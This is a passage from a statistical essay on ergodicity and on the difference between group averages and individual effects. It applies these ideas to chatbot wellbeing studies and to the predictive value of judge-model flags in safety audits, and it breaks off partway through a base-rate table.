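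For a particular user, Maria, the statement "Maria spends 1% of her days in a bad state" is true in the rotating pattern. In the fixed pattern it is false whoever Maria is, because every user spends either 0% or 100% of their days in a bad state. As in the box with the sealed wall, nobody moves between the two groups. The fixed pattern is stationary but not homogeneous. The statement "A user picked at random has a 1% chance of being in a bad state today" is true in both patterns, but it describes the random choice of a user, not how any user's days go.

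MATILDA makes the same point about a survey in which 1% of teenagers report a panic attack in the past two weeks. This does not mean that each teenager has a 1% chance of an attack in any two-week period, because a few may have frequent attacks while most never have any.

Even when both conditions hold, the two averages are guaranteed to agree only in the long run. Suppose every user in the good state has a 0.02% chance each day of entering the bad state, and every user in the bad state has a 2% chance each day of leaving it. Bad spells then last 50 days on average, and about 1% of users are in one at any time. Over many decades, every user would spend about 1% of days in the bad state. Over 100 days, though, users' histories would look much more like the fixed pattern.

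| Pattern | Users with at least one bad day in 100 days | Chance of a bad day tomorrow for a user who has one today |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating | 1,000 | 1% or less |
| Fixed | 10 | 100% |
| Same rule for all, long spells | About 30 | 98% |

The daily rate does settle one thing about individuals. Write $X_{it}=1$ if user $i$ is in the bad state on day $t$ and 0 otherwise. With $N$ users and $T$ days, adding up the spreadsheet by rows or by columns gives the same total:

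$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}X_{it}\right)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}X_{it}\right)$$

The average of the users' personal shares must therefore equal the average daily rate, whether or not the process is ergodic. If the same 1,000 people stay on the platform, this limits how many can be badly affected. At most 20 can spend half or more of their days in the bad state, because 21 would account for more than 1% of all user-days. At most 100 can spend a tenth or more of their days in it. These limits hold without any assumptions about psychology, but we can't tell from them which users are affected.

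### Comparing individuals with groups in six datasets

In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) reanalysed six datasets of repeated measurements on the same people to see how far results from comparing people differ from results from following one person over time. The participants included patients with anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress and personality disorders, as well as healthy people and 535 volunteers who kept diaries in the Netherlands. In one dataset, 43 patients and 35 healthy people rated their feelings from 0 to 100 four times a day for 30 days.

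Fisher and colleagues calculated two kinds of correlation from each dataset. The within-person correlation used one person's ratings over all occasions, and the correlation across people used everyone's ratings on one occasion. They repeated the first calculation for each person and the second for many occasions.

| Correlation between | Across people, average | Within a person, average | Standard deviation of within-person correlations |
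|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −0.39 | −0.35 | 0.22 |
| Positive and negative mood: personality disorders | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Positive and negative mood: depression trial | −0.26 | −0.33 | 0.28 |
| Positive and negative mood: mindfulness trial | −0.50 | −0.58 | 0.21 |
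| Low-arousal moods: Dutch diaries | −0.66 | −0.46 | 0.21 |
| High-arousal moods: Dutch diaries | −0.43 | −0.39 | 0.22 |

Fisher and colleagues judged that the averages agreed in four of the nine comparisons, all of them involving positive and negative mood. The heart measurements look close in the table, but the within-person correlation shrank to −0.18 after the researchers removed the carry-over from one moment to the next.

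At a given moment, the more fearful people in the sample tended to avoid activities more, with a correlation of 0.46. Within a person, the average correlation between fear and avoidance was half that. Lundh points out that some people showed no relation, and a few avoided activities less when they were more afraid. Standard treatments for phobias assume that when patients stop avoiding what they fear, their fear will fade. Fisher and colleagues therefore want researchers to test whether people without the link between fear and avoidance respond differently to treatment. That seems worth testing, though a weak correlation in a month of daily life does not by itself show that the treatment would fail.

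According to *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, a correlation across people on one occasion combines the correlation between their long-run averages with the correlation between their temporary ups and downs, much as a total covariance combines differences between and within products. The correlation between long-run averages could therefore differ from the within-person correlation even more than the table suggests.

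### Which of these results survive criticism

Fisher and colleagues also reported that group and individual averages agreed for 14 of 15 variables, while the spread was far larger within individuals than within groups. Both results show less than they may seem to. The averages had to be close because they were calculated from largely the same data, averaged across people in one case and across time in the other.

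The comparison of spreads has a more serious problem. For depressed mood, the paper gives a standard deviation of 22.01 points for individuals and 2.77 for groups, on a 100-point scale. People in a sample that mixes depressed patients with healthy volunteers must differ by much more than 2.77 points. The smaller figure is the variation among averages of 78 people, and averages of many people always vary less than the people do. With 7,800 people per average, it would be about a tenth as large, although the people would differ as much as before.

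The same applies to the paper's finding that correlations varied two to four times as much among individuals as among groups. For fear and avoidance, the standard deviation was 0.23 among individuals and 0.11 among groups. Chance alone would give a correlation of 0.46 a standard deviation of about 0.09 across samples of 78 people. Fisher and colleagues warn that only 68% of individual correlations fall in the range where group data would predict 99.7% of them. This is surprising only if one mistakes the precision of a group estimate for the spread among individuals.

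Ellen Hamaker and Oisín Ryan made this objection in a letter to the journal. *Reply to Hamaker and Ryan*, by Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia, describes the variation among groups as instability over time within the same sample. That description is fair, since each group consisted of the same people on a different occasion, but the figure still doesn't measure how much people differ from one another.

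The finding that people differ in how closely their fear and avoidance move together does not depend on this comparison. With about 130 ratings per person, chance would make a correlation of 0.23 vary between people by only about 0.08 if the ratings were independent. The observed variation was 0.23, and it was still 0.21 after the researchers corrected for carry-over between ratings, so chance alone does not explain the differences.

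*Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* (Zuidersma, Riese and colleagues, 2020) gives further evidence that an accurate average can describe very few individuals. It plots weekly symptoms over three years for 267 people who were all depressed at the start, and very few of the individual lines resemble the average line. It also describes a study of the stress hormone cortisol, which is higher on average in people with mood disorders. When researchers followed 30 individuals, the relation between mood and cortisol varied greatly from person to person. Zuidersma and colleagues therefore distinguish what is true on average from what is true in general, meaning for most people.

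### How speed and accuracy reverse

In these datasets the relation within a person was often weaker or stronger than the relation across people, but on average it never changed direction. It does change direction for typing speed and accuracy. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but a typist who speeds up makes more. Suppose Anna makes 6 mistakes per 100 words at 40 words a minute and 8 at 50, while Ben makes 2 at 80 and 4 at 90. Ben is faster and more accurate than Anna, yet each of them makes more mistakes when typing faster. This happens because typists differ from one another mainly in skill, while one typist's speed varies from minute to minute mainly with haste. The difference between typists can help an employer choose whom to hire, but a typist deciding whether to hurry needs to know how their own accuracy changes with speed.

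Brain research shows a similar reversal. In *Nonergodicity and Simpson’s paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) analysed brain scans of more than 4,000 children and adolescents. During the scans, they pressed a button to show which way an arrow pointed, but had to hold back if a stop signal appeared. A statistical model estimated how long each participant took to stop on each trial.

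Across participants, those who stopped faster had more activity in most of the brain networks examined. Within individual participants, however, several networks, including those that handle movement and spatial vision, were more active during slower stops. The estimate of stopping time depends on the model, but the relationship between activity and ordinary reaction time, which the researchers measured directly, also reversed in several areas.

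Even the average within-person result did not fit everyone. Mistry and colleagues divided the participants by how they adjusted to a run of trials without a stop signal. As the run went on, the 1,936 adaptive participants increasingly expected a signal, and the other 2,487 expected it less. In half of the networks, the relation between stopping time and brain activity had opposite signs in the two groups. Analysts who follow people over time can therefore answer a within-person question only if they also check whether those people resemble one another.

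### Whether generalizing to individuals requires ergodicity

Fisher and colleagues wrote that group findings generalize to individuals only if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried disagreed in a 2019 letter, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*. If a process is ergodic, every statistic matches between the group and the individual, but a single statistic can match without ergodicity. Suppose all users have the same average mood, but some have much larger mood swings than others. The variances differ, so the process isn't ergodic, but a survey of many users on one day would still give a good estimate of any one user's average mood.

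Adolf and Fried place processes on a continuum from ergodic to non-ergodic. They also describe "conditional equivalence", in which group and individual results match once the analyst has controlled for the ways in which people differ or change. In the alcohol example, subtracting each person's own averages from their scores would reveal the fall in anxiety that everyone shares. This requires repeated measurements of each person. Adolf and Fried acknowledge that an analyst may also have to control for so much that the remaining result means little.

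Random assignment is another way to deal with differences between people. If a company assigns users to two versions of a chatbot at random, the groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. The difference in outcomes then estimates the effect of the new version on the average person, provided that the effect is stable over time, but it does not show the effect on each person. Suppose users of the new version are distressed on 25% of days, compared with 30% for the old one. Every user might have improved by five percentage points, or half might have improved by 20 while the other half got worse by 10. Both cases produce the same average, but the difference between them would matter to a clinician.

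Fisher and colleagues already concede part of this objection in the original paper, where they mention a "continuum of scenarios" and recommend statistical models that include both kinds of variation. They answer the rest by putting the burden of proof on researchers, who should demonstrate that a result is consistent across the two levels before they apply it to individuals. The two sides are therefore closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Adolf and Fried are right that a mismatch in one statistic doesn't rule out a match in another, but that possibility isn't evidence of a match, so Fisher and colleagues are also right that someone has to check.

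### The strong view and the moderate view

Some psychologists go further than Fisher and colleagues. Speelman and McGann (2020) argue in *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data* that, because human data lack ergodicity, researchers are not justified in applying sample statistics to individuals. They want researchers to look at how many individuals actually show an effect. A later review by Speelman, Parker and colleagues, *Most Psychological Researchers Assume Their Samples Are Ergodic*, covers a year of articles in three major journals and finds that most researchers make this assumption. Jana Uher argues in *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* (Uher, Arnulf and colleagues, 2025) that psychologists should build general findings case by case, from analyses of individuals. In *Statistics is not measurement* (Uher, 2025), she also lists non-ergodicity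 among the features that make psychological phenomena hard to measure in the way physicists measure things.

A good argument for the strong view is that a single correlation can combine people for whom the two variables are related in different ways. Lundh recounts an example from the psychologist John Richters, a correlation of 0.34 between marital discord and antisocial behaviour. Discord may lead to antisocial behaviour in some people, antisocial behaviour may lead to discord in others, and the two may have no causal connection in a third group. Researchers who ask which explanation is correct assume that one of them fits everybody. Likewise, a correlation between chatbot use and loneliness could arise because some users withdraw from friends and others were already lonely.

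An assessor who takes the moderate view accepts the same mathematics but asks only which statistic the claim depends on and how closely it has to match between the two levels. MATILDA's rule is that researchers may generalize once they have established that the result of interest is identical at both levels. Hamaker and Schuurman accept that individuals usually differ at least somewhat, but note that studies also find similarities across some people some of the time.

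The moderate view is more convincing. If a process isn't ergodic, at least one statistic differs between the group and some individual, but not necessarily every statistic. *What ergodicity means for you* uses simulations to illustrate that within-person processes can be independent of the differences between people, so a group result may be uninformative about individuals. The brain study shows that a group result can even be the opposite of what happens within a person. How often either happens has to be measured.

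The table from Fisher and colleagues allows a rough test of how well the average correlation across people predicts the correlation within one person in the same sample. For positive and negative mood in the mindfulness trial, guessing zero for everyone gives a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 0.62, while guessing the group's −0.50 gives 0.22. For depressed mood and loss of pleasure, the group figure reduces the error from 0.52 to 0.36. For fear and avoidance, the error is about 0.33 with either guess. Nothing in the group data would have shown how much the group figure would help in each case.

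### Matching the statistic to the claim

For some decisions, the group figure is the right one. Zuidersma and colleagues give the example of a farmer, who cares about the yield of the whole field and not the growth of one lettuce. Similarly, a developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot often needs to know only how each performs across all users. A claim about one user needs more evidence than the group figure, and the kind of evidence depends on the claim.

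| Claim about one user | What has to match | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| "She has a bad day about once in 100." | Each person's share of bad days | The same ten users have all the bad days |
| "She is more distressed on days of heavier use." | The correlation within each person | Heavy users are distressed for other reasons |
| "If she is distressed today, she will be tomorrow." | How long each person's distress lasts | Some people recover overnight and others take weeks |
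| "She would feel better if she used it less." | The effect of cutting back on each person | Cutting back helps some people and harms others |

A match in one row does not imply a match in the next. Two people can have the same average anxiety and recover from it at different speeds. *Intra-individual versus inter-individual correlation* (Hamaker and Hoekstra, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of Kalle, whose anxiety on one day correlates at 0.36 with his anxiety the day before, and Agda, for whom the correlation is close to zero. After a bad day, Kalle can expect some of his anxiety to persist into the next, while Agda can expect little or none to. A correct flag on a single day would still mean something different for each of them.

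Collecting data on the individual user would address this problem, but a short record is not very informative. If use and distress were unrelated in one person, and each day were independent of the last, a correlation calculated from 20 days would still have a standard deviation of about 0.23 from chance alone. That is as large as the differences among people that Fisher and colleagues found for fear and avoidance. Reducing the chance variation to 0.10 takes about 100 days, and more if distress carries over from one day to the next. By then the user may have changed, so it is no longer safe to assume stationarity.

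## Running the check on chatbot users

One user's record is usually too short to reveal much, but a chatbot company or a team running a diary study has many records. Together, these can show how far people depart from their own usual state, whether they are lonelier in weeks when they use the chatbot more, and how much that relation varies among users.

### Separating a person's usual level from change

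Let $Y_{it}$ be the loneliness score of user $i$ on day $t$. An analyst begins by splitting its variation into two parts:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha + u_i + \varepsilon_{it}, \qquad \text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the overall average, $u_i$ is how far user $i$'s usual level is from that average, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is how far the user is from their usual level that day. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance that comes from differences between people. Estimating it requires asking the same people the same question at least twice and linking each person's answers.

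In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), users rated messages written by a language model. The ICC was between 0.54 and 0.82 for most ratings, so a user who found one message effective tended to find the others effective too. It was only 0.23 for perceived empathy. An ICC can be low because people really change from one occasion to the next, or because the question is unreliable, since random error counts as variation within the person.

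The next step is to centre the suspected cause, such as minutes of use, on each person's own mean. Take two hypothetical users over three days:

| User | Minutes of use | Minutes minus own mean | Loneliness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor | 10, 20, 30 | −10, 0, +10 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Tom | 50, 60, 70 | −10, 0, +10 | 8, 7, 6 |

Tom uses the chatbot more than Noor and is lonelier, by 0.1 points for each extra minute of average use. But each of them is less lonely on days of heavier use, by 0.1 points a minute. A regression line through all six days has a slope of +0.07, which describes neither relation. Entering the personal mean $\bar X_i$ and the daily departure from it as separate predictors keeps the two apart:

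$$Y_{it} = \alpha + \beta_B \bar X_i + \beta_W (X_{it}-\bar X_i) + u_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The between-person slope $\beta_B$ is +0.1 here, and the within-person slope $\beta_W$ is −0.1.

The difference can be just as large in real chat data. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked at how users replied to chatbot answers in two public corpora, and whether someone who had just questioned or disputed an answer was more likely to do it again. In the pooled data the chance was 25.5 percentage points higher. Once the model allowed each conversation its own average, the association was −2.9 points. Most of the apparent persistence came from the fact that some conversations contain far more questioning than others. (The units are conversations, not users, but the arithmetic is the same.)

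The negative sign is probably an artefact. In a short record, each reply strongly affects the average that the analyst subtracts, which pushes the association between successive replies downward. In conversations with at least ten relevant exchanges, the estimate was +3.9 points. Testing whether a user's distress carries over from one day to the next therefore requires records that are long as well as centred.

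Centring removes everything about a person that stays constant during the study, such as upbringing or a lasting illness, but not things that change. For example, a bad week at work could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to use the chatbot, and the within-person slope would then be positive even if the chatbot had no effect on loneliness.

### Letting the effect differ by person

The slope $\beta_W$ is still an average over users. A random slope lets each user have their own:

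$$Y_{it} = \alpha + \beta_B \bar X_i + (\beta_W + b_i)(X_{it}-\bar X_i) + u_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The term $b_i$ is the difference between user $i$'s slope and the average slope, and the model estimates its standard deviation, $\tau$. If $\tau$ is close to zero, the average slope is about right for every user. If $\tau$ is larger than the average slope, many users have a slope with the opposite sign. This step needs many occasions per user, and each user's chatbot use has to vary between occasions. Someone who chats for exactly 30 minutes every day contributes nothing to the estimate, no matter how many days are recorded.

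*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, fitted a statistical model with a random slope for how participants' closeness to the AI changed from session to session. The slopes had a variance of 0.12, or a standard deviation of about 0.35 points per session. If two participants start out equally close and their trends are straight, with slopes one standard deviation above and below the average, they will be about 3.5 points apart after five sessions. The standard error of the variance was only 0.01, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

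### Counting the people who show it

A standard deviation of slopes is hard to explain to a clinic or a regulator. Speelman and McGann propose a simpler summary, the pervasiveness analysis. The analyst decides how large a change in one person must be to count as the effect, counts the people who show it, and compares their share with a threshold for "most people" chosen beforehand. They suggest 80% as the threshold but do not require it.

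They try it on an older experiment in which 100 people learned to tell dangerous skin lesions from harmless ones. In the original report, half an hour of training improved accuracy by 12–15%. In the recount, the largest improvement shared by 80% of the people who practised was only 2.5 points. The result for response speed was better, with 80% of them becoming at least 30% faster.

Counting the people who improved means little without a comparison group or repeated measurements of each person. By the individual scores in the paper, 33 of the 40 people who practised were more accurate on the second test, but so were nearly half of those who did not practise (28 of 60). Speelman and McGann acknowledge that two measurements will often be too few.

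The 80% benchmark can also hide harm. In one of the paper's invented datasets, people improve by an average of 57 points, but six of the 50 get worse. The paper presents this as a case in which nobody should say that "people improve", yet 88% of them do, which passes its own benchmark. For a safety claim, the 12% who get worse may matter more than the rest. A pervasiveness count for a chatbot should therefore give the shares of users who improve and who get worse, and by how much.

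### How noise exaggerates the differences

A sceptic can reply that person-specific effects are mostly noise, so people look more varied than they are. For short records this is correct, and we can calculate by how much. If $\hat b_i$ is the effect estimated from user $i$'s data alone and $s$ is its typical chance error, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat b_i) = \tau^2 + s^2$$

Suppose a company has 20 days of data on each of 200 users and calculates each user's correlation between daily use and daily distress. The correlations average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If they follow a bell curve, 66% are positive, well short of the benchmark. But with only 20 days of data per user, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.23. Subtracting the variances gives $\tau^2 = 0.25^2 - 0.23^2 \approx 0.01$, so the standard deviation of users' true correlations is about 0.10.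 With that spread, about 85% of users have a positive true correlation, so the raw figure of 66% was an underestimate.

A multilevel model does this subtraction as part of the fitting, and it can handle records of different lengths. It also gives a better estimate for each user through partial pooling, which combines the user's own data with everyone else's:

$$\text{estimate}_i = \bar b + w_i(\hat b_i - \bar b), \qquad w_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_i^2}$$

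If 20 days of data from a user give a correlation of 0.50, that correlation gets a weight of 0.15 and the estimate for the user is 0.16, with a 95% range from about −0.02 to 0.34. If the same correlation came from 100 days, its weight would be about 0.5 and the estimate 0.30.

With 200 users, the estimate of $\tau$ is uncertain, and the true share of users with a positive correlation could be from about 75% to 100%. The usual model also assumes that individual effects follow a bell curve. If 2% of users react very badly and the rest hardly react, the model will pull the estimates for that 2% toward the average, and they may be the people the assessor is looking for. Plotting the individual estimates from the longest records is worthwhile before trusting the fitted curve.

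In the longer records that Fisher and colleagues analysed, subtracting noise in the same way barely reduces the differences between people in how closely their fear and avoidance moved together.

### Chat logs that follow the same users

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot during six months of 2024. They compared these users' conversations with a random sample of about 1,000 conversations a day from the same period.

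The population changed mainly because people who joined later behaved differently from the start. Across all users, sentences and conversations became about one and a half times as long, and simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%. These trends alone could suggest that people were learning to use the chatbot for harder things, but individual users changed much less. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, and moderately active users sent fewer messages per conversation over time, while the population average rose. Heavy users, too, already differed from light users in their earliest conversations.

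A rise in flags for emotional dependence could arise in the same way, without any user becoming more dependent. However, Hicke and Tomlinson did not measure dependence or distress. Their measure of whether a conversation had completed its task was also shaky, since two people judging it agreed only 62% of the time. They found that the average user hardly changed, but they averaged trajectories within groups of users, and they note that individual changes in different directions may have cancelled out. Their result therefore doesn't show how many users changed, which a random slope for time would help to estimate.

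A small survey shows the opposite mismatch, in which the average score rose but most people's scores did not. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) questioned 114 adults three times over about 14 months. Mean dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20, a clearly significant increase, but only 41% of participants scored higher at the end than at the beginning. Many participants, however, started near the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall.

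Their main finding is that participants with stronger motives for using AI, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, had higher scores for problematic use a year later. This difference between people may help to identify who is at risk, but it cannot show that problematic use grew in anyone, because the researchers measured it only once.

### What heavier use goes with

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They detected no significant effects of these assignments on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more tended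 to end up lonelier and more dependent on it.

Only the comparison of assigned versions was randomized, and it gives an average, which could be near zero even if voice helped some people and harmed others. Since every group had a chatbot, it also cannot show the effect of using one compared with not using one. The link with heavier use is a correlation across people who chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may choose to use it more. Neither result shows how an individual user changed. To study that, an analyst would have to compare each participant's heavier weeks with the same participant's lighter ones, and four weeks per person would leave a lot of noise.

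The same caution applies to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion study by OpenAI in which Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than three million conversations for emotional cues and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, which is a good reason not to apply the average rate to everyone. This finding does not show whether those users became more emotional over time or were already that way when they started using ChatGPT.

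Longer surveys come closer to answering the within-person question. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn followed adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but did not significantly predict a decline on a broader, more stable measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn call the analyses exploratory and urge caution. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people took at least one of the four surveys and 979 completed all four. Four surveys are enough to roughly distinguish a person's usual level from temporary changes, but people who drop out may differ from those who stay.

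With only two surveys, the separation is weaker still. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), continuing users' chat intensity at the first survey had no direct relation to their well-being at the second (coefficient 0, 95% interval −0.11 to 0.11). The model also included the time they spent with people in person, which had a coefficient of 0.14. The proposed explanation is that companions displace human company, but the researchers measured both in-person time and well-being at the second survey, so people who felt better may just have spent more time with others.

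### Taking the chatbot away

Randomly assigning chatbot use avoids the bias that arises when people choose how heavily to use a chatbot. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked access to more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the experiment, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. There was no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being.

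This is good evidence of a small average effect, mostly among people who used ChatGPT for practical tasks, but weaker evidence about any one of them. When the 14-day group described how their social interactions had changed, 41.5% of the answers mentioned an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% a worse or mixed result. This is the closest these studies come to a pervasiveness count. The 41.5% is far below 80%, though it reflects people's impressions of their social lives and not their loneliness scores. The researchers' model included a separate usual level for each participant but not a separate effect. It could hardly have estimated separate effects, since each person gave up AI only once.

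If each extra minute of use made people lonelier, as the correlation in Fang's trial might suggest, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. In the deactivation experiment, daily time spent with AI made no difference to the effect (a coefficient of 0.002). This gives some support to the idea that heavy users were lonelier for other reasons, but it is not decisive, because time spent was self-reported and every participant used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day.

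Having each person try both conditions helps, but doing so only once can't show whether people consistently react differently from one another. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people's sense of dependency on AI averaged 2.66 after a period of friendly chats with AI and 2.61 after a period of journaling, which was not a significant difference. The published statistics imply that the differences between each person's two scores had a standard deviation of about 0.45, nine times the average difference. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 54% of participants felt more dependent after the AI chats and 46% felt less dependent. The two groups may have had opposite reactions to the chats, or their questionnaire answers may have just fluctuated. To tell which, researchers would have to switch each person between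 the two conditions several times and see whether that person reacted the same way each time.

### New users and long-standing ones

Even a well-measured effect may not last, because a chatbot with memory changes along with its user. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) adapts a theory by the developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who studied people within layers of surroundings, from the immediate setting to the wider culture. The framework puts the relationship between a user and a personalised chatbot at the centre. By the 500th interaction, the chatbot has adapted to the user's preferences, and the user has learned which phrasings get useful answers and settled into routines. Pushback that a long-standing user takes as a helpful reality check might seem cold to a newcomer.

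Tests of chatbots therefore cannot safely assume homogeneity or stationarity, in the sense used in the previous section. After hundreds of exchanges, people assigned to the same version of a chatbot may no longer be using equivalent chatbots. And a designer who tests a change on new users, then releases it to people with thousands of interactions, "is assuming an invariance that cannot be assumed".

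Fabes and colleagues offer no new data and call their framework descriptive, not causal. Evidence from other studies is mixed. In the deactivation experiment, loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer when they stopped using it, which fits the idea that AI becomes part of a person's routine. But early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways. The Copilot logs give some support to that explanation, since heavy users stood out from the beginning and the average user's habits barely changed.

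The warning about new users holds under either explanation, because newcomers are a poor stand-in for long-standing users whether those users changed or were different all along. But the explanation affects how a developer should test an update. If the two groups were always different, testing on a random sample of existing users will cover both. If people and their chatbots change each other, the developer also has to follow the same users over time, measuring their reactions after ten, a hundred and a thousand interactions.

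## Working out how often a flag on one conversation is right

A moderator often has only one conversation, flagged by a judge model, and rarely has months of data on the user. The moderator has to combine the judge's sensitivity and specificity with the base rate to find out how likely the flag is to be right (its positive predictive value).

### Deriving the predictive value

Let $C$ mean that a conversation has the condition and $F$ that the judge flags it. Sensitivity is $P(F\mid C)$, but the moderator wants $P(C\mid F)$. Bayes' rule connects the two:

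$$P(C\mid F)=\frac{P(F\mid C)\,P(C)}{P(F)}$$

The judge can flag a conversation correctly or by mistake, so $P(F)$ is the sum of both possibilities. With $\pi$ for the base rate, this gives

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

The rule is easier to use with odds:

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

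The last fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which a flag raises the odds. The hypothetical judge in the first section had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so its likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05, or 18. At the 10% base rate used there, a flag raises the odds from 1:9 to 18:9, which is the same 67% probability as before. At a base rate of 0.1%, a flag raises the odds from 1:999 to 18:999, a probability of less than 2%.

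Raising this judge's sensitivity to 100% would lift the ratio only from 18 to 20, while cutting its false flags from 5% to 0.5% of non-cases would lift it to 180. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pinterest tunes its prompts to minimize false flags, as long as the labelling model still catches enough real violations. Pinterest does this because if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are wrong.

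### What clinicians found in the Ash audit

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. The users had agreed to share their data for research. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the company helped fund the research of a fifth.

A judge model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash has a separate safety classifier, which shows the user a banner with crisis resources. Clinicians reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not.

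| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Readings, out of four, needed for a flag | 1 | 3 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Left for clinicians to review | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed by clinicians | 45 (16%) | 35 (51%) |

The team raised the threshold because the September setting produced more false flags than the clinicians could keep up with. Neither percentage is the judge's positive predictive value, because the clinicians did not review the flags the classifier had also raised, and those were probably right more often. A review of flagged conversations also can't reveal the cases the judge missed.

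To fill both gaps, the researchers drew 600 conversations at random from the 20,000 and gave them to clinicians who did not know what the judge or the classifier had decided. At the December threshold, the results were:

| | Clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Clinicians found neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 589 | 589 |
| Total | 6 | 594 | 600 |

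The judge caught all six cases and cleared 589 of the 594 others, a specificity of 99.2% (95% interval 98.1% to 99.7%). But only 6 of its 11 flags were right, or 55%, and with so few flags the 95% interval is wide, from about 23% to 83%. Stamatis and colleagues say they set the judge to favour catching cases because clinicians check its flags afterwards. That makes sense for their purpose, but a moderator with no clinician to ask could conclude little more from a flag than that the conversation is about as likely as not to contain suicidal content.

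The perfect sensitivity is very uncertain because it is based on only six cases, and its 95% interval runs from 54.1% to 100%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) recommends a calculation that never treats an estimated sensitivity of 100% as known. For the Ash figures, this gives an average estimate of 93%. Six cases also cannot represent all the ways people talk about suicide. One Ash user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. The safety classifier missed the coded messages, although the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

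The chatbot offered crisis resources in all six confirmed cases. From this, Stamatis and colleagues conclude that it fails in at most about 0.5% of conversations. They use the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* when no failures occur in *n* trials, here 3/600. But the chatbot had no opportunity to fail in 594 of the 600 conversations. For a relative of someone who told Ash about suicidal thoughts, the relevant record is zero failures in six cases, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as 46%.

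A flag's predictive value also depends on the claim it is used to support. Of the 800 conversations the judge flagged in the two months, clinicians found three in which a user mentioned self-harm and received no crisis resources. A flag from this judge is therefore moderate evidence that a user is thinking about suicide or self-harm, but hardly any evidence that the chatbot handled the conversation badly.

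### Carrying the figures to rarer conditions

About 1% of the sampled Ash conversations contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Rates are lower for most chatbots, which are not mental health products. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company warns that these figures may change significantly as its methods improve. Its later post, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), gives no new rates.

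The next table shows what a detector with the Ash judge's error rates would do at different base rates.

| Base rate | True flags per million | False flags per million | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 4,209 | 99% |
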